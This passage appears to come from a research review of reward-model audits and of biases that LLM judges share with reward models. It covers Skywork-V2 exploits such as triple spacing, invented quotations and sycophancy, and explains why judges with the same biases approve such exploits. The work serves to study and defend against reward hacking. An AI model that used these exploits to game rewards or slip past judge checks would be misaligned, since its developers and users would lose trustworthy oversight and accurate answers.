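A rewriter can spoil the test by changing more than it should. Wang and colleagues therefore used three rewriters from different companies on the final test data: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5 mini then checked the edits. For 16 of the 17 final attributes, it found the attribute in more than 90 per cent of the rewritten responses, and it gave most edits 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing nothing else. GPT-5 mini had made some of these edits itself, so the check isn't fully independent.

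A search that keeps the most extreme of 320 results will also keep some that were extreme by chance, so every surviving attribute is tested again on held-out data. The result for triple spacing replicated, with a judge win rate of 0.03 in the training batch and 0.02 on the held-out data.

The significance test combines results from the three rewriters. Each produces a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least this strong by luck if the attribute had no effect. Wang and colleagues take the second smallest of the three and double it, so that one careless rewriter cannot make the result significant alone. They then multiply by 17, the number of candidates, which is a Bonferroni correction for the lucky results that appear when testing many candidates. The final figure must be below 0.01, so the second-smallest p-value must be below about 0.0003.

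They recommend a manual check at the end, because a proposed attribute may be only a special case of a broader flaw, or something that tends to accompany it.

### What the audit found in Skywork-V2-8B

Seven of the 20 topics yielded a total of 17 candidates. Ten had a significant effect on both the reward and the judge's preference, three only on the reward, two only on the judge's preference, and two on neither. The table shows a selection, with the range across the three rewriters. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout.

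| Attribute added | Topic | Change in reward | Judge's win rate | Significant for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.00 to +1.27 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 | Yes |
| Claim to learn continuously | AI consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 | Yes |
| Advice to see a mental health professional | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 | Yes |
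| Clarifications of technical terms in brackets | AI consciousness | +1.47 to +2.16 | 0.26 to 0.39 | Yes |
| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | −0.17 to +2.08 | 0.11 to 0.55 | Yes |
| A sentence on "what would change my view" | Political opinions | +1.71 to +3.08 | 0.33 to 0.59 | No |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | +0.88 to +0.96 | 0.50 | No |

The rewriter made up the quotations. For example, one user asked whether a newspaper had published a correction, and the model originally responded that it couldn't provide this information. The rewriter added a denial from an editor-in-chief named Jane Doe. Edits of this kind raised the reward model's score by more than a point on average.

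Wang and colleagues suspected a broader flaw and wrote a more general attribute, "invented details", before they saw the test results. Adding this attribute to responses raised the reward by 2.52 and had a judge win rate of 0.156. For this test, they told the rewriters to keep refusals as refusals and answers as answers. Otherwise, the reward might have risen because the rewrite answered a question that the original had refused.

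The triple-spacing flaw depends heavily on the topic. Extra spaces raised Skywork-V2-8B's reward by 2.37 points on conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.68 on workplace emails. The effect was positive for 13 topics and negative for 7. The simple average over all 20 is +0.07, so an audit that pooled all the prompts would have found almost no effect.

One attribute in the table, encouragement to gather evidence, passes the significance test but shouldn't, because only GPT-5 mini's edits show both effects the definition requires. When GPT-5 mini added the encouragement, the reward rose by 1.73 and the judge preferred the new version only 32 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5's edits raised the reward by 2.08, but the judge preferred them 55 per cent of the time. Grok's edits lowered the reward by 0.17, and the judge preferred them 11 per cent of the time. The attribute passes because the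 test checks the reward and the judge's preference separately, and two rewriters meet each requirement. Another of the ten attributes, a description of common mistakes that get wrongdoers caught, has nearly the same problem. If the test required both effects from the same two rewriters, eight of the ten would remain.

### Flaws that the definition cannot find

If the reward model and the judge both rate responses higher for having a bad attribute, $J(A)$ is above 0.5 and the search discards the attribute. The audit therefore cannot find errors that the two models share, however large they are. For example, if a reward model has ten real flaws and the judge shares four of them, the audit can report at most six. If the judge shared all ten, the audit would report none, the same result as for a perfect reward model.

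Wang and colleagues nearly make this point when they say that their setup works for any two models, even where neither is strictly better, to find attributes that raise one model's ratings and lower the other's. The output is a list of disagreements, and calling them flaws of the reward model assumes that the judge is right about each one.

A discarded attribute produces no variations and never reaches the final test. An easy remedy would be to also publish the attributes with a high $R(A)$ and a $J(A)$ above 0.5. Most would probably be real improvements, such as correct facts, but the list would also include any shared errors that the search had proposed and measured. A person could read through it without running more judgements.

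The definition also misses attributes that neither improve nor worsen a response. "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 but did not change the judge's preference, so it doesn't count as a bias. Yet if the better of two responses leads by 0.5 points, adding the phrase to the worse one puts it ahead by about 0.4, which makes it an exploit. An attribute with a win rate of exactly 0.5 can therefore produce many exploits even though the edited pairs contain none.

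Wang and colleagues' recall experiment, which tests whether their method overlooks flaws, does not measure either loss. They planted a preference for one of three attributes: an opening such as "Sure", section headers, or bulleted lists. The reward model also served as the judge. Whenever the attribute was present, they added a fixed amount $b$ to its score as the reward model and subtracted $b$ from its score as the judge. They added random noise to both scores to imitate the influence of everything else in a response.

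The language model that proposes attributes often found the planted one even when the noise was much larger than the signal. It did best when some sampled responses had the attribute and others didn't. Wang and colleagues infer that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. That inference is fair for biases that the judge dislikes, but their test covered only those, because they gave the judge and the reward model opposite preferences. A real judge may well like headers and lists too, in which case the search would propose these attributes and then discard them.

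### How much the choice of judge matters

Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, and they are probably right about the most blatant attributes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected triple spacing in 98 per cent of pairs, and it is hard to imagine a competent judge preferring it.

The expectation is weaker for the milder attributes. An opening line that claims to offer objective analysis without political bias had win rates between 0.36 and 0.41, and a judge with slightly different preferences could raise these above 0.5. Capable judges can disagree widely about the same kind of flaw, as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 405B did in the Adv-RM experiment. The judge also acts in every round of the search, so a different judge would change which attributes survive to produce variations, as well as the final verdicts.

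Skywork-V2's developers had language models help people select its preference data, so the reward model may favor some of the same features as a language model judge and share some of its errors. A newer judge than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from September 2025, would probably make fewer mistakes overall, but the remaining ones might still match the reward model's. Wang and colleagues tested only one judge, so their results don't show whether they would.

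*BiasScope* automates the search for unknown biases in judges, which could reveal the flaws a particular judge is likely to miss. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models, including the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2, on benchmarks such as GSM8K-MC, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions. These questions have known answers, so the test needs no judge, but it cannot cover matters of taste, such as how to talk to someone who believes in conspiracy theories.

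### Attributes that may be false alarms

The judge can also make the opposite error and label a good attribute a flaw. Of the ten confirmed attributes, the most doubtful is advice to see a mental health professional, which had the largest effect on the reward. Most people would call this good advice for a user in distress, and the proposed attribute includes the condition "if the topic is causing distress".

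In the three published examples of the edited pairs, however, the users ask about chemtrails, a stolen election and whether Tupac Shakur is alive in Cuba, and no user mentions distress. The rewriters added the advice in 99.9 per cent of responses, so the experiment tested a model that gives it to nearly everyone who believes in a conspiracy theory. The judge's preference for responses without the advice seems reasonable, since the advice can come across as an insult.

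The false alarm would come later, if a developer read only the attribute's description and trained the reward model to penalize advice about mental health. The judge preferred the version with the advice in 17 to 26 per cent of pairs, so someone who wanted to repair the flaw safely would start by reading those pairs.

Whether the clarifications in brackets are a flaw is a matter of taste. In one published pair, the rewriter explained "computer program" as "software algorithm", which is no clearer. But a reader new to the subject might welcome an explanation of "waveforms", and the judge preferred the clarified version in about a quarter to two-fifths of pairs. The invented quotations and the claims to learn continuously are much more clearly flaws, because they put false statements into the response.

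Some of the measured effects may come from the editing, which can lengthen a response. Many of the published originals are one-line refusals. When the rewriter added the advice about distress to "I can't help with that", the response grew from 5 words to 18, although the rewriter was instructed to keep the length about the same. The reward model may have scored the edited response higher just because it was longer. A control edit that adds an equally long, neutral sentence would separate the effect of the advice from the effect of length.

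Clumsy edits can also lower the judge's win rate. In one pair, the rewriter inserted its addition into the middle of a refusal with a stray vertical bar, and a judge could reject that version for the bar alone. "Hope this helps!" is an accidental control, because its win rate of 0.50 shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not penalize every edit. But adding a fixed phrase at the end is about the easiest edit there is. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier method that corrects for this damage with a double rewrite. A rewriter adds the attribute and then removes it, so that both versions in the comparison have been rewritten.

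### RewardExplainer's test in both directions

He and colleagues (September 2026) start with two different responses that the reward model has already scored. They train a small language model, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, to name the behaviours that led to one response's higher score. They call such a behaviour a mechanism, which plays the same role as an attribute in Wang and colleagues' work.

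The test of a mechanism uses two edits. A rewriter adds the mechanism to the lower-scored response $y^L$ and removes it from the higher-scored response $y^H$, and the same reward model scores the results. The mechanism passes if

$$r(y^L_{+m}) - r(y^L) > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(y^H_{-m}) - r(y^H) < 0$$

He and colleagues then train the explainer to prefer passing mechanisms to failing ones. After this training, between 38 and 48 per cent of its proposals passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. For GPT-4o without special training, the figure was 35 to 38 per cent.

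Testing removal is useful because Wang and colleagues tested only what happens when an attribute appears, but removing an attribute well is harder than adding one. When GPT-5 mini made edits from a plain instruction, it rated its additions at 9.38 out of 10 on average and its removals at 7.97. The average for removals rose to 9.32 when He and colleagues first had a language model identify the exact phrases that expressed the mechanism.

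The test is weaker in other respects, because it covers only one pair of responses and counts a change of any size. Wang and colleagues required the effect to appear with two rewriters, and averaged over many edited pairs for each (roughly 250, judging by the width of their confidence intervals).

Passing also doesn't show whether the mechanism is bad. In one example, a user asks for the solution of $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is $v = -1$. The higher-scored response gives 24 and the lower-scored one gives 4. One mechanism that passes is "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process", a good habit that happened to accompany a wrong answer.

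To find biases, He and colleagues keep only mechanisms from pairs where the reward model disagrees with the human preference label. GPT-5.5 then merges the remaining mechanisms and removes those that seem related to real quality. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an older open reward model, they obtained six suspected flaws, including padding, needlessly polished language and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty.

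The human label means this method can catch errors that the reward model and the judge share. If both like padding but people don't, the pair still enters the analysis, whereas Wang and colleagues' rule would discard the attribute. This advantage depends on the labels coming from people. UltraFeedback, the main dataset in He and colleagues' training, takes its ratings from GPT-4. If the pairs for bias discovery also came from UltraFeedback, their labels came from a language model too. GPT-5.5 can also remove a shared error when it filters the list, and it works from descriptions of the mechanisms, without a controlled comparison of responses with and without them.

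A human label also applies to the whole response. People may have preferred $y^L$ because $y^H$ contained a factual mistake, while the mechanism that raised the score of $y^H$ was a clear layout. The layout would then be wrongly suspected of being an exploit. Ruling this out requires comparing the same response with and without the mechanism, as $J(A)$ does.

He and colleagues do use a judge when they build training data to repair the reward model. GPT-4o inserts a suspected flaw into a response that had already lost a preference comparison. A separate call to GPT-4o then checks that the winning response is still better and that only the losing one has the flaw. Because the winner was already better before the edit, this check cannot show that the inserted flaw made the losing response worse. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 of 3,000 sampled pairs passed this check and a length limit.

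The retrained reward models provide some independent evidence. On RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to reward hacking, RM-Mistral-7B rose from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent after retraining on data that targeted the discovered flaws. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so about seventy per cent of the gain did not depend on targeting those flaws. The targeted data accounted for more of the gain on JudgeBiasBench, which tests for known biases. There the score rose from 69.0 to 74.5 with targeted data and to 70.1 with ordinary data.

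A 1.7-billion-parameter model from Skywork-V2, the family that Wang and colleagues audited, improved the least. It gained about one point on each benchmark, which was less than half a point more than it gained with ordinary data. The six flaws listed above came from RM-Mistral-7B. He and colleagues ran a separate search for Skywork, so either that search found little that mattered or the two benchmarks do not test for what it found.

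## Biases that judges share with reward models

A judge can expose a reward model's flaw only if it doesn't share that flaw. Tests have found much the same weaknesses in reward models and judges. Both tend to favour long or neatly formatted answers, a confident or authoritative tone, agreement with the user, and text that resembles the output of particular language models. If one of these features raises the reward of a poor response, it may also lead the judge to mistake the response for a good one.

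*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes biases from ordinary errors. A judge that approves a wrong square root because it can't do the arithmetic has made an error. A judge has a bias if its verdict changes with a feature irrelevant to quality, such as a bold heading. A more capable judge should make fewer errors, but it won't necessarily have fewer biases.

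### What a shared bias does to the judge's score

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a response has true quality $Q$. The reward model scores it $R = Q + B$ and the judge scores it $J = Q + C$, where $B$ and $C$ are the two models' biases. The variables $Q$, $B$ and $C$ each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The biases have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5 with each other and none with quality.

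Now take responses with a reward 3 standard deviations above average. The standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so their reward is 4.24, and

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid R] = \frac{R}{2} = 2.12, \qquad \mathbb{E}[J \mid R] = \frac{(1+\rho)R}{2} = 3.18$$

On average, half of the reward is quality and half is the reward model's bias. The judge's score includes half of that bias, so it overrates these responses by 1.06 points. If the judge's bias were independent of the reward model's, the judge's average score would be 2.12, which is the responses' actual average quality.

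These responses are still better than average. A suspect with the same reward of 4.24 but a quality of 0 is an exploit. If the judge compares it with a plain response that has a quality of 1 and no bias from either model, the judge wrongly prefers the suspect whenever $C$ is above 1. Since $B$ is 4.24 for this suspect, $C$ has a mean of $4.24\rho$ and a variance of $1-\rho^2$.

| Correlation between the biases | Average judge score at a reward of 4.24 (true quality 2.12) | Chance that the judge approves the exploit |
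|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.59 | 2% |
| 0 | 2.12 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 2.65 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 3.18 | 90% |

The judge's bias has the same variance in every row, so all four judges would do equally well on a benchmark of ordinary responses. They differ only on responses that a search has picked for high reward. Asking the judge again or swapping the order of the responses doesn't help, because $C$ depends on the response and is the same on every call.

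### Reward models and judges on the same items

Applying this to real models requires knowing how much their biases overlap. JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, comes closest to measuring that. It tests seven reward models and eleven judges on the same edited pairs.

Human annotators have ranked the two original responses in each pair. For style biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash adds a feature to the worse response and removes it from the better one. The score is the flip rate, the share of pairs that a model ranked correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it. The table gives flip rates in per cent for the four strongest judges, all from 2025, and four of the reward models.

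| Model | Length | Formatting | Citations | Confident tone | Agreement with user | Specific details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judges** | | | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 5.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| **Reward models** | | | | | | |
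| Skywork-V2 (from Qwen3-8B) | 12.5 | 22.2 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 7.8 |
| Skywork-V2 (from Llama-3.1-8B) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 13.7 | 7.9 |
| Skywork v0.2 (from Llama-3.1-8B) | 22.2 | 46.8 | 6.6 | 21.6 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 21.4 | 50.2 | 12.4 | 28.1 | 16.6 | 26.8 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two Skywork-V2 models have very similar bias profiles. All three are weakest on formatting and hardly react to citations. But similar rates do not mean that the same pairs fool both the judge and the reward model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flips on 11.2 per cent of the length pairs, and the Qwen-based Skywork-V2 on 12.5 per cent. With Claude as the judge, it would approve about one in nine of the pairs that fool the reward model if their failures are independent, and about nine in ten if they overlap as much as possible. Which is closer to the truth cannot be determined from the published rates.

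Some of the flips are also noise. Across all the features that apply to it, the Llama-based Skywork-V2 went from right to wrong on 288 pairs and from wrong to right on 243, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.056). The benchmark has no neutral edits, so it can't show how many verdicts would change from rewriting alone.

Another problem probably makes the rates for strong judges too low. Zhou and colleagues wanted to discard pairs where the edit had changed which response was better, so they kept a pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human ranking. This filter also discarded every pair where the added feature fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together with other checks, it left 291 of the 500 length pairs, and nobody knows how many of the discarded pairs were shared errors.

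### Length and formatting

A model has a length bias if it prefers longer responses even when they are no better than shorter ones. In JudgeBiasBench's example, the short, correct answer is that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the longer, wrong answer opens with "After detailed examination of the decimal values". A model has a formatting bias if it prefers responses with bold text, headings and lists even when they are no better than plain ones.

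Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured preferences for length and structure using pairs of responses made by double rewriting. They tested four reward models and three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models chose the version with lists or similar structure 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 per cent of the time. Length was one of the two features on which the judges differed most from human preferences.

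Formatting is a less clear case. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 per cent of the formatting pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. People like lists too, so if human preference is the gold reward, a model that rewards lists is mostly right on these pairs. The preference is a flaw only where the formatting hides a worse answer.

Recent reward models may be biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* tested this with school mathematics questions. Each question had a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect answer of about 180, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 480. A model without length bias would pick the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often with or without padding. An older reward model based on DeBERTa picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it less often,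 sometimes preferring the short wrong answer to the long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

The direction of the length bias also depends on the material. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, the reward from the Llama-based Skywork-V2 still rises with length (correlation 0.27). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of the four models it compared, but not in Skywork.

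A judge that favours long responses will make different errors depending on how the reward model treats length. If the reward model also favours length, the suspects from a search will tend to be padded, and the judge will approve too many of them. If the reward model penalizes length, the suspects will tend to be short, and the judge will prefer the longer comparison response. It will then confirm the real exploits, but it will also flag good short answers as exploits. An experimenter could check for this by sorting the verdicts by which response was longer.

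### Authoritative and confident tone

Two related biases involve tone. A model has an authority bias if it gives credit for citations and expert sources whether or not they support the claim. It has an assertiveness bias if it prefers a confident falsehood, such as "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9", to a plain statement of the truth.

Reward models show the second bias clearly. *One Bias After Another* put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A reward model that can answer the question should rank the four versions like this:

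$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

All five reward models violated the last inequality, because they preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. When only the correct answer had the hedge, their accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average. In another test, each answer ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence. The level that the reward model preferred correlated only weakly with whether the answer was right, with correlations ranging from near zero to 0.35.

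*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites experiments by Lee and colleagues in which language model judges marked down expressions of uncertainty and people did not. The bias was weaker in JudgeBiasBench, where flip rates for confident tone were between 5.9 and 11.6 per cent for the four strong judges. Citations flipped even fewer verdicts for most of them.

Emotional tone can have a much larger effect on some judges. In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff reran the tests from CALM, a 2024 benchmark of judge biases, for *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). They tested seven language model judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and eight typed decision models. Typed decision models, such as JEV, return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone reduced a typical typed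 decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 per cent.

The emotional tone appeared on the better response in half of the cases and on the worse one in the other half, and an extra test split fake citations the same way. Testing both placements matters because a cue can raise or lower a judge's opinion of a response. If a judge distrusts citations, adding them only to the worse response won't reveal that bias, since the judge will just reject that response more firmly.

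A judge that penalizes hedging may share the reward model's preference for a confident wrong response over a correct but hedged one. An audit that used such a judge on edited pairs would classify "states guesses as facts" as an improvement and drop it from the list of suspected exploits.

*One Bias After Another* reduces this flaw without a judge by removing a direction from the reward model's internal activations. The direction is the difference between the model's average activations for hedged answers and for direct ones. Removing it reduced the penalty for uncertainty in all five models and left their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1 per cent. The test questions had known answers, so measuring the improvement didn't require a model that might have the same bias.

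### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a preference for responses that agree with the user or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. For example, if a user writes that they believe 0.11 is larger than 0.9, a sycophantic response tells them they are absolutely correct.

*One Bias After Another* measures how often reward models switch to a wrong answer when the user suggests it, using only questions that the model ranks correctly when the user offers no opinion. The rate should be zero, but it was 24 per cent for the Qwen-based Skywork-V2 with 8 billion parameters, 31 per cent for the Llama-based one, 43 per cent for a 0.6-billion-parameter version, 58 per cent for a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 63 per cent for the DeBERTa model. Removing a direction from the activations, which worked for hedging, could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement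 with right ones or causing some other loss.

In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the judges favoured flattering responses more often than the reward models did. The users' questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. People chose the more flattering of two responses about 50 per cent of the time, and the reward models' overall rate was similar, but the judges chose it 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Checking with one of these judges would therefore have made sycophantic exploits look better than the reward score did.

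This seems to conflict with JudgeBiasBench, where agreement with the user flips only 8 to 15 per cent of the strong judges' verdicts, even though both studies included Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results probably differ because the two responses in a JudgeBiasBench pair also differ in quality, and the judge usually detects this. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to keep everything but the flattery equal, so a small preference was enough to decide most pairs. A judge may therefore reject a sycophantic response that contains a plain factual error but approve one that is only a little worse than the alternative. This makes it especially unsuitable for audits that use edited pairs, which are close in quality by design.

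Both studies used judges from 2025 or earlier. Lukassen and colleagues tested newer judges with CALM, but it has no test for agreement with the user, so their results don't show whether the judges of late 2026 have improved in this respect.

### Preference for the judge's own or similar text

Self-preference has two definitions in this literature. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines it narrowly, as the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior response over an equally inferior one from another model. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) notes a broader sense that includes favouring any output similar to the judge's own. The broader sense is more useful for confirming exploits, because the suspected output rarely comes from the judge itself but often comes from a related model.

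*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* calls for comparing a judge's evaluation of its own inferior response with its evaluation of another model's inferior response, because judges do badly on hard questions regardless of who wrote the answer. A model that fails a problem and then approves its own solution may favor its own writing, or it may just be unable to solve the problem. Both lead to false acceptances, but switching to an equally capable judge from another company should remove the first cause and not necessarily the second.

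Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured false acceptances directly. They asked judges whether a program would pass particular tests, which they could check by running the code. For each judge, they took the tests that a program had failed and counted how often the judge said it had passed. They divided the rate for the judge's own programs by the rate for programs from unrelated models:

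| Judge | Verdicts correct | False acceptance of own programs relative to others' |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 times |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 times |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.7 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 times |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and had by far the highest ratio. It almost never missed a failure in another model's program, so missing even a modest share of the failures in its own programs gives a large ratio. The ratio also compares different failures, and GPT-5's programs probably fail on harder tests than Gemma's, although Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty. On IFEval, where the criteria are simple instructions such as using no commas, GPT-5's ratio was only 1.5, with enough uncertainty that there may be no effect.

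With the open models, self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than when the judge checked one criterion at a time. This is awkward because pairwise comparison is the natural format for confirming an exploit.

The preference extends to other models in the judge's family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared responses from all four. An obvious measure of bias, how much more a judge supports its own family than the others, mostly reflects the quality of that family's responses (the correlation was 0.95). By this measure, Qwen looks strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi looks unbiased, but Qwen wrote the best responses and Yi the worst.

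Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the family of the response fixed and changed the judge. If $P(j,f)$ is the average support that judge family $j$ gives to responses from family $f$, the corrected measure is

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

Each of the four judges gave its own model's responses more support than the other three judges did. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's responses an average support of 0.620, compared with 0.544 from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. The average difference of 6.7 points changed little when the researchers allowed for response length and human judgements of quality. The judges were weak by 2026 standards, and more than half of their verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the order of the responses, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current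 models.

Earlier work with other models supports this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 9 judges with 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models whose answers to a set of hard questions resembled its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider as the judge.

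Reward models have a bias of this kind too, though researchers measure it differently. *One Bias After Another* asks whether a response earns more reward if it is typical of a particular language model $m$. Let $s_m(y|x)$ be the log-probability per byte that model $m$ assigns to response $y$. The measure of typicality is

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y|x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y|x)$$

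Subtracting the median for the other models removes the effect of text that is easy for every model to predict. Across 4,800 responses and ten language models, the correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. For some combinations, it was 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, which corresponds to 4 to 16 per cent of the variation in how a reward model ranks responses. *One Bias After Another* also cites a finding by Malik and colleagues that reward models rank text from their own base model's lineage slightly higher.

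The check depends partly on which model wrote the comparison response. If the same model wrote both responses, a judge's general preference for that model's text cancels out. If the comparison comes from another family, such as a stronger model's reference answer, a judge related to the model that wrote the suspected exploit starts out biased towards the exploit. Based on the results for the four open families, that bias would be enough to change some close verdicts but few clear ones. Gibberish should be easier to catch than smooth, typical text with little content, because a judge that favours predictable text will tend to reject gibberish.

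### Biases that nobody listed in advance

All of these tests start from a known bias, while *BiasScope* (February 2026) searches for others. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, adds a known bias to the wrong answers in a set of pairs. The judge picks the better answer in each pair and explains its choice. When it chooses wrongly, it has to explain its mistaken reasoning further, which tends to reveal more of what influenced it. The larger model reads these explanations and proposes new biases. *BiasScope* then tests each proposed bias on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, and keeps it if adding it to the wrong answers raises the judge's error rate.

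The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open judges. The biases include preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that repeat the source text word for word. On average, they raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points. The number of biases found in each judge is probably too high, because any increase in the error rate counts, however small, and some increases will be due to chance.

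Length may also explain more of the effect than *BiasScope* acknowledges. In one check on a different benchmark, the added biases raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9 to 46.4 per cent, but also made the wrong answers about a third longer. When the researchers cut the answers back to their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9 per cent. Most of the increase disappeared, but *BiasScope* concludes that length is not the key factor because some of it remained. Cutting the text may also have removed the added bias, so the test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the bias.

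The biases also affected stronger judges. The researchers took ten biases found in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, added them to JudgeBench answers, and kept the pairs that Qwen3-32B got wrong in both orders. After human checks, 1,178 pairs remained. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer on 74.7 per cent of them, while Doubao-Seed-1.6, a 2025 model from ByteDance, did so on 20.4 per cent. Because Qwen3-32B had already misjudged every pair, both figures measure shared weaknesses more than ordinary accuracy.

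*BiasScope* tested no reward models, so it doesn't show which of these biases they share with judges. A developer could find out by scoring the edited answers with a reward model. Any bias that raises both the reward and the judge's error rate can let exploits pass the check. Because the correct answers are known, the developer wouldn't need another judge to identify these biases.

### Why the biases coincide

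Preference data is one possible cause of these shared biases. If human annotators slightly favour lists, a reward model can learn to reward them, and a judge trained on similar data, or against such a reward model, can learn the same preference.

There is good evidence that reward models pick up these biases from their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the data behind their four reward models. When only one of two responses had a list or similar structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. The trained models exaggerated these tendencies. On the edited pairs, the biased features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. When the researchers trained reward models on extra pairs in which the biased response lost, the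 average gap between the models' and people's preference for the biased versions fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points.

In JudgeBiasBench, Skywork v0.2 has a flip rate for formatting of 46.8 per cent, against 20.4 per cent for one of the Skywork-V2 models. Both start from Llama-3.1-8B, but the V2 model has a much larger and more carefully selected training set. The V2 model that starts from Qwen3-8B has almost the same rates as the Llama-based one, so for these style biases, the training data seems to matter more than the starting model.

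The evidence that judges get these biases from preference data is mostly circumstantial, because the companies that make the strongest judges don't publish their training data. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training a model specifically to judge may make it rely on superficial features, since several specialized judges did badly. But those judges started from weaker models, and their results include a counterexample. Selene-1-Mini, which was trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had an overall flip rate of 23.9 per cent, against 31.6 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B itself, so the effect of training a model to judge seems to depend on the data.

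A second possible cause is pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (January 2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models that start from Llama and those that start from Gemma. The differences remained in reward models trained from both with the same source and amount of preference data. A reward model and a judge from the same family may therefore share value biases even if their preference data has nothing in common. The experiment doesn't cover length or formatting, where the Skywork comparison suggests that the starting model matters less.

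Familiarity with the text is a third possible explanation, mainly for self-preference. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to each response. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own model family as to other text. Controlling for this difference reduced the measured effect of family by 61 per cent. They present this as a description, not proof of a cause, since family resemblance could produce both the high probability and the preference.

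Models also train on one another's output. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studies judges that favour a model because it was trained on data from the judge or a related model, where two models are related if one learned from the other or both belong to the same family. The study covers models that write responses, but reward models could acquire a judge's biases in the same way. For example, a reward model trained on the GPT-4 ratings in UltraFeedback learns some of GPT-4's preferences, including mistaken ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to reduce self-preference by changing response style and training data. The same changes could be used to test how much each factor contributes to self-preference.

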